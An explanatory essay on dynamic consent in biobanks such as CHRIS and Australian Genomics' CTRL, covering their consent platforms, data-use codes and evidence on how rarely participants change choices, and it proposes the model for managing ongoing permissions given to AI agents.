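# Dynamic consent as a model for authorizing AI agents

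## What is dynamic consent, and why compare it with authorizing an AI agent?

Dynamic consent is an ongoing process of asking people for permission to use their health data and biological samples in research. Participants consent through an online platform, which keeps them informed about the research over the years and lets them change, narrow or end what they agreed to. The idea developed in Britain and Italy in the 2000s and has since been used mainly in biobanks, which store human samples and linked health data for long-term research.

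People now give similar permission to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out a person's task. Like a biobank participant, someone who connects an agent to an email account and a payment card agrees to things that nobody can yet list. Biobanks have tried several solutions to this problem, and some have been in use for more than a decade.

### What nobody knows when a participant signs

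Medical research relies on informed consent. *Informed Consent in the Genomics Era* (Mascalzoni, Hicks and colleagues, 2008) splits it into two steps. Researchers explain a study's procedures, outcomes, risks and benefits in detail, and participants who have understood and considered this agree to take part on those terms. This description fits a drug trial well, because a trial has one protocol and an end date, but it fits a biobank less well, because a biobank collects samples before scientists have thought of most of the questions they will use them to study.

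The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study enrolled 13,393 adults from a rural district in the Italian Alps between 2011 and 2018. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) reports that all of them agreed to let the study's biobank store their samples for 30 years. One benefit of storing samples for so long is that laboratories can process them with techniques developed later. A person who signed in 2011 was therefore agreeing to studies that might begin in 2040.

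The risks also differ from those of a drug trial, because the information in a blood sample can do far more harm than drawing the blood. In their 2008 essay, Mascalzoni and colleagues listed the loss of insurance or work, discrimination, and the breakdown of families when a test reveals that a supposed relative is unrelated. Removing names gives only weak protection, since a genome identifies its owner and reveals something about the owner's children too.

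### Four ways to ask

Suppose a woman gives blood to a biobank in 2026, and in 2035 a drug company applies to use the sample in a heart disease study. What happens next depends on the form of consent she gave.

Study-specific consent means a fresh agreement for each new study. The biobank has to find the participant, describe the heart study and wait for her answer. The main advantage is that she knows exactly what she is agreeing to. But people move house or stop replying, and Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014), in *Dynamic consent*, warn that renewing consent is slow and costly and that many participants can drop out along the way. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* explains that this also harms the science, because the collection loses the data of people who do not renew and its quality declines. Repeated contact and requests to decide can also wear down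 people's attention, a problem known as consent fatigue. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, fear that people who receive too many requests will begin to answer out of habit, in which case their consent would no longer protect them.

Broad consent replaces all those requests with one agreement, given at the start, to a range of future research under stated rules of governance. In 2035 the biobank checks the company's application against its rules and, if the application passes, releases the sample. The woman does nothing and may never hear of the study, although some biobanks that rely on broad consent, UK Biobank among them, do send participants regular news. She has to trust the people who apply the rules. (Blanket consent goes further and covers all research without limit.)

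Critics doubt that anyone can be informed about research this loosely described. The 2008 essay from Italy called the usual reply, that participants can always withdraw, a fig leaf, because withdrawing fully would mean deleting every file and backup and destroying every portion of the sample, which gets harder as the data multiply. Broad consent can also run into legal problems. *Dynamic Consent* (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, 2017) recounts how the Swedish data protection regulator temporarily suspended LifeGene, a population biobank that had already enrolled many people, because it considered the biobank's broad consent too vague about the research to satisfy forthcoming rules.

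With meta consent, people decide in advance how researchers should ask for their consent. The ethicists Ploug and Holm have each person choose between a request for each study, broad consent, blanket consent and refusal for every type of data and every type of research. The woman might have told the biobank always to ask her about commercial research and never about public research, in which case the drug company's application would reach her and a university's would not. She could change these settings whenever she liked, and Ploug and Holm think she should get regular reminders to review them.

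Ploug and Holm tested the idea with a smartphone app in 2016. Of the 1,000 Danish adults they invited, 221 completed it, half of them in less than four and a half minutes. More than three-quarters found the choices easy to understand. Their answers depended on who was doing the research: 62% wanted to be asked each time for private commercial research, compared with 30% for public research. Ploug and Holm concede that the sample probably leaned towards people at ease with technology. The app also measured whether users felt they understood the choices, which doesn't show that they did.

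Under dynamic consent, the woman manages her consent on a platform that she can open at any time between 2026 and 2035. Kaye and colleagues define it as a "personalised, communication interface to enable greater participant engagement in clinical and research activities". They call it dynamic because it allows contact over time. Participants can consent to new projects or change earlier choices as their circumstances change, and can be confident that the changes will take effect. So the woman might give broad consent in 2026, switch to case-by-case requests after an illness in 2031, and refuse the drug company in 2035 while leaving her sample available to everyone else. Kaye and colleagues observe that without such a platform, she could often only accept whatever the biobank approves or leave it altogether.

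Dynamic consent doesn't require a participant to decide on every study. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues stress that it differs from study-specific consent, and that a platform can support whichever kinds of consent suit the research. Kaye and colleagues likewise present it as a tool for obtaining and managing consent, and reject the idea that it competes with broad consent. A participant can give broad consent through the platform, turn off all messages and never log in again. Study-specific, broad and blanket consent differ in how much a person agrees to at one time. Dynamic consent lets the person revisit that agreement later, however much it covers. Critics argue that this takes participants and researchers more effort than it is worth.

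### Where the idea came from

Teare, Prictor and Kaye (2020), in *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research*, trace the term "dynamic consent" to a British project called Ensuring Consent and Revocation, or EnCoRe, in 2008. Its academic and industrial partners included the London School of Economics, a law and technology center at Oxford and the company HW Communications (EnCoRe, 2013). The project dealt with personal data in general, and biobanking was one of its three case studies. On the project's web page, the University of Oxford's *Ensuring Consent and Revocation*, the researchers complained that organizations often offer people a single, vaguely worded choice, which gives them no real control over their information and no assurance that a later change of mind will be respected.

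EnCoRe's slogan was that giving consent should be as easy as turning on a tap, and revoking it as easy as turning the tap off. In *EnCoRe Project Response*, a submission to the European Commission, Kanellopoulou (2009) argued that consent obliges whoever holds the data to respect the person's wishes for as long as the use lasts. Kanellopoulou also remarked that privacy researchers had neglected revocation, the technical step that makes a permission stop working. Without that step, withdrawal, the person's decision to end the permission, has little effect.

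Researchers in South Tyrol, a province of northern Italy, developed a similar approach from a different starting point. They wanted to follow a population for decades, and the Italian Privacy Code of 2003 required specific consent, and renewed consent for new studies. Contacting thousands of people again on paper would have cost too much, and broad consent seemed legally and ethically unsuitable. The 2008 essay proposed a circular process of communication instead. The first form would cover only the interview, the physical examination and the storage of data and samples. Participants would then opt in or out of further genetic tests as these came up, through meetings, letters, emails or text messages, and the community's reactions could change the study's policies.

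CHRIS put a version of dynamic consent into practice in 2011 and called it "interactive" consent. Under this hybrid model, participants agree broadly to research within named areas of health and quite specifically to the rules on access and sharing, and they can revise some of their answers later.

EnCoRe started from people's ability to withdraw consent, and the South Tyrol group started from communication with participants. Later definitions still tend to emphasize one or the other. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research*, a paper on human biological material in South Africa, distinguishes a narrow sense, in which dynamic consent is a channel between researchers and participants, from a broader one, in which participants can also change their decisions in real time. Both communication and control matter for AI agents, because the ability to withdraw an agent's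 authorization is of little use to people who don't know what the agent has been doing.

### Agents, principals and mandates

A man might let an AI agent handle his email and household shopping for a year. He connects his inbox and a payment card and tells the agent to answer routine messages, keep the kitchen stocked, and stay under a monthly limit. He is the agent's principal, the person it acts for. The mandate is the continuing permission he has given it, with its scope and limits. A biobank's consent form lets researchers study something the participant gave them, whereas a mandate lets software act in the principal's name.

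In January the man imagines the agent replying to the dentist and ordering coffee. By September it may be drafting an answer to a lawyer about his late mother's estate, or renewing a subscription whose price has doubled. Like the woman with the blood sample, he gave permission before anyone knew what others would use it to do.

Common software can make the gap wider than he realizes. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a dialog that appears when an agent is about to email a financial report. The user can pick "Allow" or "Always Allow", but "Always Allow" silently authorizes all future emails, to any recipient and with any attachment. Purchases also carry legal weight. According to *Anumati* (2026), the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for American states, binds people to contracts their electronic agents form, even if they are unaware of them. When the services an agent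 uses change their terms and the agent carries on under the old ones, the principal's legal exposure grows without any notice.

Researchers who work on AI agents have begun to describe the problem of consent in terms familiar from biobank ethics. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report on a three-day workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed the risks of agents. One conclusion was that existing mechanisms treat consent as a single event, granted to one service for one stated purpose, which suits agents badly because one instruction can set off a chain of actions across many services. In their example, an agent gives the user's address to a restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another restaurant that the user might have preferred from the start, but the first restaurant already has the address. They add that the significance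 of the same authorization may change from day to day.

That is expert opinion, but it has some experimental support. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) reconstructed the permission rules of eight agents in commercial or public use, then tested three agent systems directly. It found that authority an agent had obtained legitimately could remain exploitable after the situation that justified it had changed. Matching permissions more finely to requests reduced the problem but did not remove it, because time still passed between consent and action.

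Some proposals for AI agents already closely resemble dynamic consent. *Delegation Rights* (2026) argues that a person's delegation to an agent acting in their online accounts is valid only while they continue to authorize it. It says this authorization should be explicit, granular and revocable, that permission for one task should not extend to others, and that users should have logs of what the agent did and when. Technical research has paid less attention to what happens after a user first grants permission. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already granted, although most of the commercial agents it examined did. Biobanks have worked on this part of the problem for longer and have records of how participants behaved.

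No published trial appears to have used a dynamic consent platform to manage an AI agent's permissions. Work on dynamic consent and AI mostly addresses other questions. *Legal protection of personal health information in medical AI applications in China* proposes dynamic consent for the health data that developers feed into medical AI, but does not address an agent's authority to act. In *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*, Norval (2019) explored whether machine learning could predict the consent decisions of 67 people and so spare them repeated requests.

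The closest match to dynamic consent is a proposal for AI agents that help manage a patient's care over long periods. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* recommends that patients be able to refuse whole classes of delegated action and to narrow or withdraw their authorization as care goes on. Patients would renew their authorization after material changes, but routine adjustments would need no new formal consent. The paper also recommends that the means of withdrawing not depend solely on the agent whose authority the patient is challenging. Biobanks never had to consider this safeguard because a blood sample cannot interfere with its donor's wishes.

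## How does a dynamic consent platform work?

Participants answer questions on a website, and the platform stores their latest answers in a database that the study is supposed to check before it shares anything. Platforms differ in whether participants have to use them. In CHRIS, the South Tyrolean study, the platform is part of enrollment, so everyone who joins must answer its questions. CTRL (pronounced "control") belongs to Australian Genomics, a research program on bringing genomic testing into ordinary health care. It is optional for people who have already signed a consent form.

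### Twelve questions in South Tyrol

The CHRIS study sent invitation letters to every adult in 13 municipalities of one Alpine valley, writing to all the members of a family at the same time to trace how diseases run in families. *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* (Pattaro, Gögele and colleagues, 2015) describes how people then enrolled. Those who booked an appointment received a brochure at home and later came to a study center in the hospital at Silandro. They watched a nine-minute film about the handling of data and samples, the risks, and their rights. They could then put questions to a study assistant before filling in the consent form on a screen. Assistants needed about 20 minutes to explain the study to each person before the film was introduced, and less than five afterwards.

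The form has twelve questions. Mascalzoni and colleagues set out which answers a participant is free to choose and which she can change later:

| Can she refuse, and can she change her mind? | What the question covers |
|---|---|
| "Yes" required to take part, fixed afterwards | Having the examination and giving blood and urine; knowing that researchers will draw up family trees; knowing that taking part brings no economic benefit; knowing the purpose of the research |
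| "Yes" required to take part, changeable only by withdrawing | Processing of data and samples; storage of data; storage of samples in the biobank |
| Free choice, changeable at any time | Sharing of data; re-contact; what happens to data and samples after death or incapacity; return of individual results |

The remaining question is whether the participant wants to collect her medical report at the center or receive it at home.

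If someone answers "no" to a required question, the assistant explains why the study needs a "yes". If she still refuses, she can't take part. The questions about what she knows also test her understanding. For instance, a "no" to the family tree question may mean she hadn't realized that researchers would link her to her relatives.

The adjustable questions offer finer choices. A participant decides separately whether to share her data with research partners who have signed a binding agreement and with institutions that open their databases to researchers generally. She can choose whether, after her death or incapacity, the study destroys her data and samples, makes them anonymous, or keeps using them within the limits of her consent. She can also ask to receive all results, none, only those that matter for her own health and that she can act on, or only those that may matter for her relatives.

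Someone who refuses all sharing can stay in the study, and the study's own researchers can still use her data. Mascalzoni and colleagues think some people would have declined to join or dropped out without this option. That is plausible, but CHRIS has used dynamic consent from the start, so there is no earlier version of the study to compare with.

Participants chose among four options for the return of results, but the researchers hardly expected to provide this service. According to *Return of research results (RoRR) to the healthy CHRIS cohort*, the genetic data from the first phase weren't good enough for doctors to confirm a finding, and the researchers weren't looking for known disease variants. They told participants this in the brochure and the film.

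After the visit, participants can see and change their answers in MyCHRIS, a password-protected area of the study's website. They can also telephone the study center, which matters because a 2014 survey found that older participants were less comfortable with the digital platform. Each answer goes directly into the study's database under the participant's code, so software can filter the data by what people have allowed. For example, a researcher preparing a file for an outside database can leave out everyone who refused that kind of sharing.

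When its follow-up phase began in 2019, CHRIS asked participants to consent again and made their accounts more secure. Biasiotto, Pramstaller and Mascalzoni (2021) explain in *The dynamic consent of the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS)* that participants can look around with a username and password. They also need a one-time code, sent by email or text message, for any step with consequences, such as changing an answer, joining a new sub-study or downloading clinical records. Changes made this way have legal force. People who don't want a MyCHRIS account can send a signed letter with a copy of an identity document, which is safer than a phone call but takes much more effort.

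### A second consent in Australia

Suppose Helen, who has a disease of the heart muscle, joins Australian Genomics' study of inherited heart conditions in 2021. At the clinic she agrees to have her genome sequenced and signs a form that includes broad consent to future research. The recruiter also mentions CTRL, and the study database emails her a link and a study number so she can register.

Haas, Teare and colleagues (2021) report in *‘CTRL’* that the designers originally planned for recruiters and participants to work through the online consent together. But clinics lacked tablets and computers, and recruiters worried about lengthening an appointment that was already long and complicated. The team therefore kept the ordinary consent form and offered CTRL afterwards.

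When Helen first logs in, the platform takes her through five steps:

1. She watches a three-minute animated video about dynamic consent.
2. She confirms that she understands the genomic test and agrees to it.
3. She does the same for taking part in the research.
4. She chooses which results she wants to receive.
5. She chooses who may use her samples and data in future, and for what.

Each point is a short statement with further information underneath for those who want it. The designers chose this format after interviews with patients and staff, who described consent forms as long, wordy and mostly unread.

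Steps four and five contain 17 optional items. Helen can answer each one "yes", "no" or "not sure", and every item starts on "not sure" (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluation of CTRL*). In practice "not sure" counts as "no", so the study may not use her data in a given way until she actively agrees to it.

Someone who never registers for CTRL remains under the broad consent she signed at the clinic. Under the published rules, someone who registers but leaves every item untouched has allowed less than someone who never registered. During development, testers complained that the meaning of "not sure" was unclear. The study team does contact people who register and choose nothing.

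Helen takes ten minutes over it. In step four she asks to hear about incidental findings (results nobody was looking for) if doctors can act on them. She also wants to know whether she carries a condition her children could inherit. In step five she allows universities, non-profit organizations and government bodies to use her data, and leaves companies on "not sure". She agrees to health research but not to research on populations and ancestry. She also asks for a notice every time the study shares her data for new research.

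When she has finished, she sees a dashboard of her completed and remaining tasks. From there she can read news about the study or write to the researchers, who reply by email. CTRL copies the most important answers into the main study database. Staff can search this database at any time, and it keeps the full history of changes. CTRL also sends staff a daily email listing new registrations and changed choices.

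Helen gives one list of organizations and one list of purposes, and each purpose applies to every organization on the list. She therefore can't allow companies to study heart disease while letting only universities study ancestry. The designers first considered letting people choose purposes separately for each kind of organization, but they dropped the idea because it would have required a large grid of questions that might intimidate people or take too long.

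### Turning answers into codes

Answers like Helen's are useful only if someone can compare them with a researcher's request years later. The wording of consent forms makes that hard. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a form that forbids "commercial use". Some data access committees have taken this to bar companies altogether, while others have taken it to bar commercial purposes, whoever pursues them. Interpretations also change over the years, so researchers may use data in ways that participants never agreed to.

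The Data Use Ontology is a shared vocabulary meant to prevent this. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, an international standards body for genomic data, approved it in 2019. In 2021 it had 25 terms, each with a permanent identifier whose meaning never changes. Some terms are permissions, such as general research use, health or medical research, research on a specific disease, and research on population origins or ancestry. Others are modifiers, which add a limit or condition to a permission, such as allowing only not-for-profit use.

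The software can match data to studies because the permissions form a hierarchy. Research on a specific disease is a kind of health research, and health research is a kind of general research. When a scientist searches for data to study melanoma, the software offers her datasets whose participants agreed to melanoma research, health research, or general research, because the last two include melanoma. Permission for a narrow category doesn't extend to the broader ones, so a scientist studying ancestry can't use data from people who agreed only to melanoma research.

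Suppose that in 2023 a state health department applies for data on people with heart muscle disease. In the vocabulary, its purpose is research on a specific disease. Helen's answers translate into permission for health research, which covers that purpose, and she has also allowed government bodies to use her data. If a company applied for the same data, the study would have to leave her out, because her answer about companies is still "not sure".

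Most repositories attach the codes to a whole dataset. Australian Genomics wanted to attach them to each person's data, because individual choice requires it. Haas and colleagues saw several difficulties with this when they designed CTRL. Many databases weren't ready to include or exclude individuals according to their choices. Detailed choices might leave groups too small to be worth studying. A dataset whose membership keeps changing may also weaken conclusions that depend on how often a genetic variant appears in it.

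Experience with the vocabulary is also more limited than the number of datasets using it suggests. Lawson and colleagues counted more than 200,000 datasets labeled with its codes in early 2021, but nearly all came from one Japanese network that treats each sample as a dataset, while Australian Genomics had 14.

### What the committee still decides

Even when the codes match, a data access committee decides whether to release the data. The committee reviews researchers' applications on behalf of whoever holds the data. Under the policy of Australian Genomics (2022), its committee may include data managers, bioinformaticians, outside experts, patient representatives and people from the study that collected the data.

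When someone from outside its partner institutions applies, Australian Genomics first checks that they are a genuine researcher. The committee then reviews the proposed use and checks that a research ethics committee has approved the project and that the applicant has accepted the terms. Helen's answers can't settle any of this. Whatever she has answered, the researchers who lead the heart study may also refuse access to their participants' data if they have a strong justification. Successful applicants sign an agreement that forbids them to try to identify anyone.

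Software can take over part of the work of reviewing requests for data. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* describes DUOS, a platform run by the Broad Institute, a genomics research center in the United States. The researcher and the data holder both use terms from the Data Use Ontology, and an algorithm compares them and tries to reach the decision a human committee would. In an evaluation that Lawson and colleagues cite, the vocabulary covered about 96% of the consent terms in the datasets examined. Some of the system's developers also carried out that evaluation, and the 96% figure doesn't measure how often the algorithm agrees with the committee.

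Committee members like the software's help but don't want it to make the decision. In a global survey reported in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 86% of members saw better record keeping as a benefit of such software, and 71% saw more consistent reviews as one. All the members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* rejected full automation. One reason was that a scientifically sound project can still raise ethical or cultural concerns, and recognizing them takes knowledge of where the data came from and what people there would think of the research. One member said this is partly why committees include community members.

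The software would change these people's jobs, so some caution from them is unsurprising. But the point about context is good. The code "research on a specific disease" accurately describes both a heart disease study that Helen would welcome and one that she would find insulting.

### Helen changes an answer

The committee approves the health department's application. Before any data leave, the policy requires staff to check each participant's current preferences in the study database. Helen's preferences allow the sharing, so the department receives her coded data with her name removed, and she gets an email about it. She can also find the project on a public web page where Australian Genomics lists every approved project that has received participants' data.

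The email makes her uneasy. When she agreed to government research, she had imagined hospital doctors, not a department holding her genome. She logs in, and this time she sees the dashboard instead of the five steps. She opens the page on future sharing and changes "government" from "yes" to "no". Her other answers stay the same.

The new answer replaces the old one in the study database, which keeps the old one in its history. Staff see the change in the next daily report. When another government body applies, the study must leave out Helen's data. The committee doesn't need to discuss her case, and she doesn't have to explain herself to anyone or leave the study. But the health department keeps the data it already has, because the policy doesn't allow the study to recall data it has released.

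Every part of this example exists, but the full sequence is rare. In the pilot of CTRL, no participant went back and changed an answer.

### One study at a time in Queensland

CTRL and CHRIS mostly ask about types of use, while ATHENA, the Australians Together Health Initiative, lets people decide about individual studies. The program aims to recruit more than a million patients of Queensland's public health system, according to *Insights From the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform* (Xiong, Bonner and colleagues, 2024). It asks them for two broad permissions. One lets researchers use their health records from family doctors, hospitals and registries, and the other lets the program contact them about new studies.

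New studies then appear on the person's page of the platform. She opens one, reads about it and signs on the screen. The platform gives her a receipt and emails her a copy of what she signed, and she can withdraw later. A log records every change to the data. Staff who administer the platform can add studies and rewrite descriptions, but no user can edit a consent response. This protects the participant from the people who run the system as well as from outsiders.

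The pilot version was deliberately small. It offered former COVID-19 patients one study of long COVID, and agreeing to it only released their contact details to the researchers, who would then get in touch. Xiong and colleagues count two consent choices in ATHENA, against 13 mandatory and 21 optional ones in CTRL. (This is more than the 17 optional items in the CTRL team's own evaluation, and neither paper explains the difference.)

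At a design workshop, health care staff had asked for three more features that the first version did not include. They wanted participants to be able to see which publications had used their data and to search for studies of a particular illness. They also wanted a link to death records, so that the program wouldn't send automatic messages to people who had died. The CTRL team had also run into this problem and left it unsolved.

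### Who writes the questions

Helen can only change her answers to questions that Australian Genomics decided to ask. She can't add a question or alter the committee's rules or membership. The research team can change the questions, and according to Australian Genomics' *Expanding research consent one ‘yes’ at a time*, a newer version of CTRL can take a plug-in that lets the team change the platform itself.

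CHRIS is the clearest case because its designers intended it. Participants accept the areas of research (cardiovascular, neurological, metabolic and cancer-related health), the 30 years of storage, the rules on access and the oversight bodies as one package, and can change some answers within it. A participant who supports heart research but objects to one particular heart study cannot refuse only that study. She can stop her data from being shared with partners or leave CHRIS.

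According to Eurac Research, the institute that runs CHRIS, an access committee compares each project with the consent participants gave. If the project falls outside the agreed areas, the study contacts participants again to tell them about it and ask for their consent. Participants receive news of research within the agreed areas but aren't asked to approve it, so a study with thousands of members doesn't need thousands of decisions for each project.

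The consent questions themselves can change, and participants as a group have had some influence on them. In 2018 CHRIS was preparing studies that would call people back because they carried particular genes, so it needed a new policy on results. The researchers asked participants what they wanted, then rewrote the question around four example diseases that differ in how serious, inheritable and treatable they are. Participants also sit on a committee that evaluates major changes to the project. But some changes came from the scientists' needs. The follow-up consent asks for access to medical records and for permission to grow cell lines that divide indefinitely in the laboratory, neither of which was part of the original form.

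The people who design the frame also decide how to treat a participant who doesn't respond. In CTRL, an item Helen never touches counts as a refusal. In CHRIS, the ethics board decides for each new study outside the agreed areas whether participants must opt in or opt out. Someone who never opens the message is included only if the board chose opt-out.

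## Do participants use the controls, and do they find them a burden?

Unlike Helen, who went back to her settings after an email made her uneasy, nobody in the real CTRL pilot went back to theirs. On other dynamic consent platforms, a small minority of participants changed their choices, mostly soon after first answering. Anyone who hopes to manage an AI agent's permissions through a similar settings page needs to know why so few people make changes, and whether repeated requests to decide would wear them out. There is less evidence on these two questions than on how many people made changes, because most of the studies were small and several recorded little besides the changes themselves.

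### Signing up

Most people offered CTRL never reached its consent questions. Haas and colleagues report that recruiters offered the platform to 226 people at their appointments for the heart study. Sixty-six declined immediately, and only 35 (15.5%) registered and stayed in the study. After recruitment closed at the end of 2021, the team emailed 353 people who had never been offered the platform and 121 who had let the offer lapse. Of these 474 people, 56 (11.8%) registered.

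Most people who registered did so promptly. About half of the 35 signed up within a day of their invitation. Of the 56, 23 signed up within a day of the first email and another 12 within a day of the reminder.

ATHENA, the Queensland program, did much better than CTRL. Of the 59 people who were sent its platform, 44 logged on. Staff had telephoned each of them first and created their accounts, and the platform asked for only two decisions. Xiong and colleagues suggest that all of these may explain the difference from CTRL, though they can't tell which mattered. The 59 were also a selected group. The team had drawn 99 names at random from patients who had already agreed to further contact, but couldn't reach 32 of them, and eight more refused.

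The best evidence on sign-up comes from a much larger study, Mackenzie's Mission, which screened Australian couples for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition. Most of the couples enrolled through a portal built on CTRL. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic data sharing*, analyzed the choices of 18,212 people. Each could answer ten optional questions about future use of their samples and data. Those who skipped the questions gave broad consent on another page.

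Among the 17,950 people who enrolled through the portal without help, 22.6% answered at least one of the questions. This low rate may reflect where the questions were placed more than weak demand for granular choice, meaning a separate yes or no for each kind of use or user. Of the portal users who answered nothing, 91% had never opened the page, which was marked optional and sat on a dashboard away from the other enrollment steps. Another 86 people, most of whom had technical trouble with the portal, enrolled through a substitute form that led them through every page in order. The questions were still optional there, and 87% answered them. In an early pilot, all 132 people answered them with a staff member beside them.

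The researchers didn't assign people to these routes at random, and 86 is a small group. Still, the gap between 23% and 87% is very wide, and the questions were the same. Haas and colleagues conclude that many of those who ended up with broad consent may not have actively preferred it.

### Changing an answer

Website analytics cover 86 of CTRL's 91 registered users, and 67 of them (78%) logged in only once. One person looked at the news page and nobody opened the contact page. Between March 2020 and July 2022, no one returned and changed a choice.

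Of the 91 participants, 58 had asked Australian Genomics to notify them every time the study shared their data for new research. By the time Haas and colleagues wrote up the evaluation, 50 had received at least one notice, and five of these had received two. None logged back in, either to change a permission or to stop the notices.

None of the 91 people in the pilot changed an answer, which by the usual statistical standard rules out a true rate above roughly 3% for similar people over a similar period. If the rate were 3.3%, the chance that none of the 91 would change an answer would be 0.967^91, or a little under 5%. Any lower rate fits the data. In a program of ATHENA's intended size, with a million patients, 3% would be 30,000 people.

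The pilot was also short for most of its users. The 56 who joined in the second round did so after December 2021, so the study observed them for about seven months at most, whereas dynamic consent is meant for studies that last decades.

CHRIS, the South Tyrolean study, had far more participants and covered a longer period. Mascalzoni and colleagues found that 22 of its 13,393 participants (0.16%) changed a choice between 2011 and 2018. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, and the latest came more than five and a half years after it. Fourteen changes concerned whether the study should contact the participant about findings relevant to health, nine concerned data sharing, eight concerned what happens to data and samples after death or incapacity, and two concerned re-contact in general.

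RUDY is a British platform for people with rare diseases, with a sister project in Japan. Hamakawa, Kogetsu and colleagues (2021) report in *The practice of active patient involvement in rare disease research using ICT* that 23 people had registered in Japan by April 2020, 28 months after the launch. None had changed a setting, but with so few people, the true rate of changing settings could be as high as 12%. The British platform had 2,708 registered patients by then, so its logs would be very useful, but Teare and colleagues say only that most had not updated their decisions.

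Mackenzie's Mission recorded the most changes. Of the 4,081 portal users who had answered the optional questions, 272 (6.7%) later changed at least one answer, typically seven. But 61% of the changes came within an hour of the person's first answer, so most people were probably still filling in the form. Another 614 changes came more than a day later. If the people who made them also changed seven answers each, there were about 90 of them, or 2% of the users. This rough estimate is low enough to be consistent with CTRL's zero.

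| Platform and period | People with choices on record | People who changed one | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mackenzie's Mission, about three years | 4,081 | 272 | 6.7%, or roughly 2% without first-day changes |
| CHRIS, 2011 to 2018 | 13,393 | 22 | 0.16% |
| CTRL heart study, March 2020 to July 2022 | 91 | 0 | 0%, though a true rate of up to 3% would fit |
| RUDY Japan, December 2017 to April 2020 | 23 | 0 | 0%, though a true rate of up to 12% would fit |

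The design of the questions explains part of the gap between Mackenzie's Mission and CHRIS. In Mackenzie's Mission people could answer "unsure", and 80% of all changes replaced an "unsure" with a "yes" or a "no", with twice as many going to "yes" as to "no". Only 14% took back a "yes". CHRIS makes everyone give a definite answer at the start, with a study assistant in the room, so its participants had no "unsure" answers to change later.

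### Why do people leave their settings alone?

Participants who don't revisit their choices may be content with them, may have forgotten the platform exists, or may have had no reason to look at it since. Teare and colleagues suggested that participants in the RUDY study in Britain might be content or might instead lack motivation, which could result from either forgetting the platform or having no reason to return. They also wondered whether people like the idea of control more than using it. These explanations call for different remedies, except contentment, which calls for none.

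Some evidence suggests that participants were content with their choices. In Mackenzie's Mission, 44 people belonged to couples who had contacted the staff with questions about their data. They were about twice as likely as other portal users to answer the optional questions, and they said "yes" only 26% of the time, compared with 66% across the whole study. So people with misgivings tended to act on them at the start. In CHRIS, more than 98% of participants agreed to each kind of data sharing, and few of them may ever have had second thoughts. In CTRL, 19 users logged in more than once and left their choices unchanged, though the analytics don't show why they came back. However, Mascalzoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which biobank donors' preferences about their samples did change over time.

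The effect of reminders gives some support to forgetting as an explanation for low use. Three months before the Mackenzie's Mission portal closed, the study emailed participants to tell them that the answers on record at closing would be final. Before it closed, 43 people made 219 changes. *Cohort Profile* (Lundin, Melotti and colleagues, 2025) followed up the 3,832 people who had joined CHRIS between 2011 and 2013. When CHRIS invited them back about a decade after their first visit, 67% came, 21% refused or didn't respond, 8% were out of reach and 4% had died. Most were therefore still interested in the study, although attending a medical examination is different from reviewing a settings page. However, the CTRL notices were also reminders, and they brought nobody back.

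That could be because the notices told people only about sharing they had already allowed, so there was nothing to react to. Participants responded more to events that affected them personally. In Mackenzie's Mission, 42 people made 202 changes in the week after they received their genetic results. One person who had turned CTRL down at the clinic registered eleven months later, two days after getting a test result. Haas and colleagues saw no response in the portal when news broke in September 2022 of a large data breach at an Australian telecommunications company. After a breach at a health insurer the following month, one person changed five answers, all towards less sharing. Neither company was connected to the study, so the news may not have seemed relevant.

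Even the effect of the test results is ambiguous. Participants had to log in to see them, and the link to the consent questions was just below them on the dashboard. The results may have changed how people thought about research, or people may simply have noticed the link. The effect of the closing email is just as hard to interpret, because it both reminded people and set a deadline.

A study with a few thousand users could separate the explanations:

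- **Contentment.** Ask a random sample to answer all the questions again, without showing them their old answers. If the two sets match, people are content. If many differ, the saved settings no longer describe what people want.
- **Forgetting.** Send a plain reminder, with no news in it, to a randomly chosen half of the users. If they make more changes than the other half, some of them had forgotten.
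- **Nothing that matters.** Record the dates of real events, such as a test result, a new type of data user or a breach in the study itself, and compare the rate of changes before and after each one. The plain reminder is needed here as well, to show how much of the response comes from being contacted at all.

The platform should also count visits that end without a change. Someone who logs in, reads her settings and leaves them unchanged has confirmed them, whereas someone who never logs in may not remember what they are. CTRL logged visits but had too few users for researchers to learn much from the logs. Mackenzie's Mission had enough users, but the researchers couldn't link its website analytics to the participants.

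### Looking for consent fatigue

Using CTRL took little time. Users who joined at recruitment averaged 10 minutes and 22 seconds per session, and those who joined later averaged 7 minutes and 51 seconds. Their active use may have been shorter, since the website logged people out only after ten idle minutes. A few sessions ran much longer, up to 55 minutes.

Haas and colleagues report observing no consent fatigue, which they define to include the burden of continuing contact and continuing requests to decide. More than 90% of registered users answered every consent question, nobody asked for less contact, and nobody who received a sharing notice logged in to turn the notices off.

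The evidence for this finding is weak. The 91 users were volunteers from a study of 600, and anyone already tired of forms and emails could simply not register. The evaluation didn't ask the other 85% why they stayed away. Users also had little to get tired of, because in more than two years nobody received more than two notices about sharing, and the study never asked them to make a new decision. The evaluation therefore couldn't test the second half of its own definition. The 50 people who left their notices on are weak evidence too, because switching them off meant logging in, and a person who is tired of emails is more likely to delete them.

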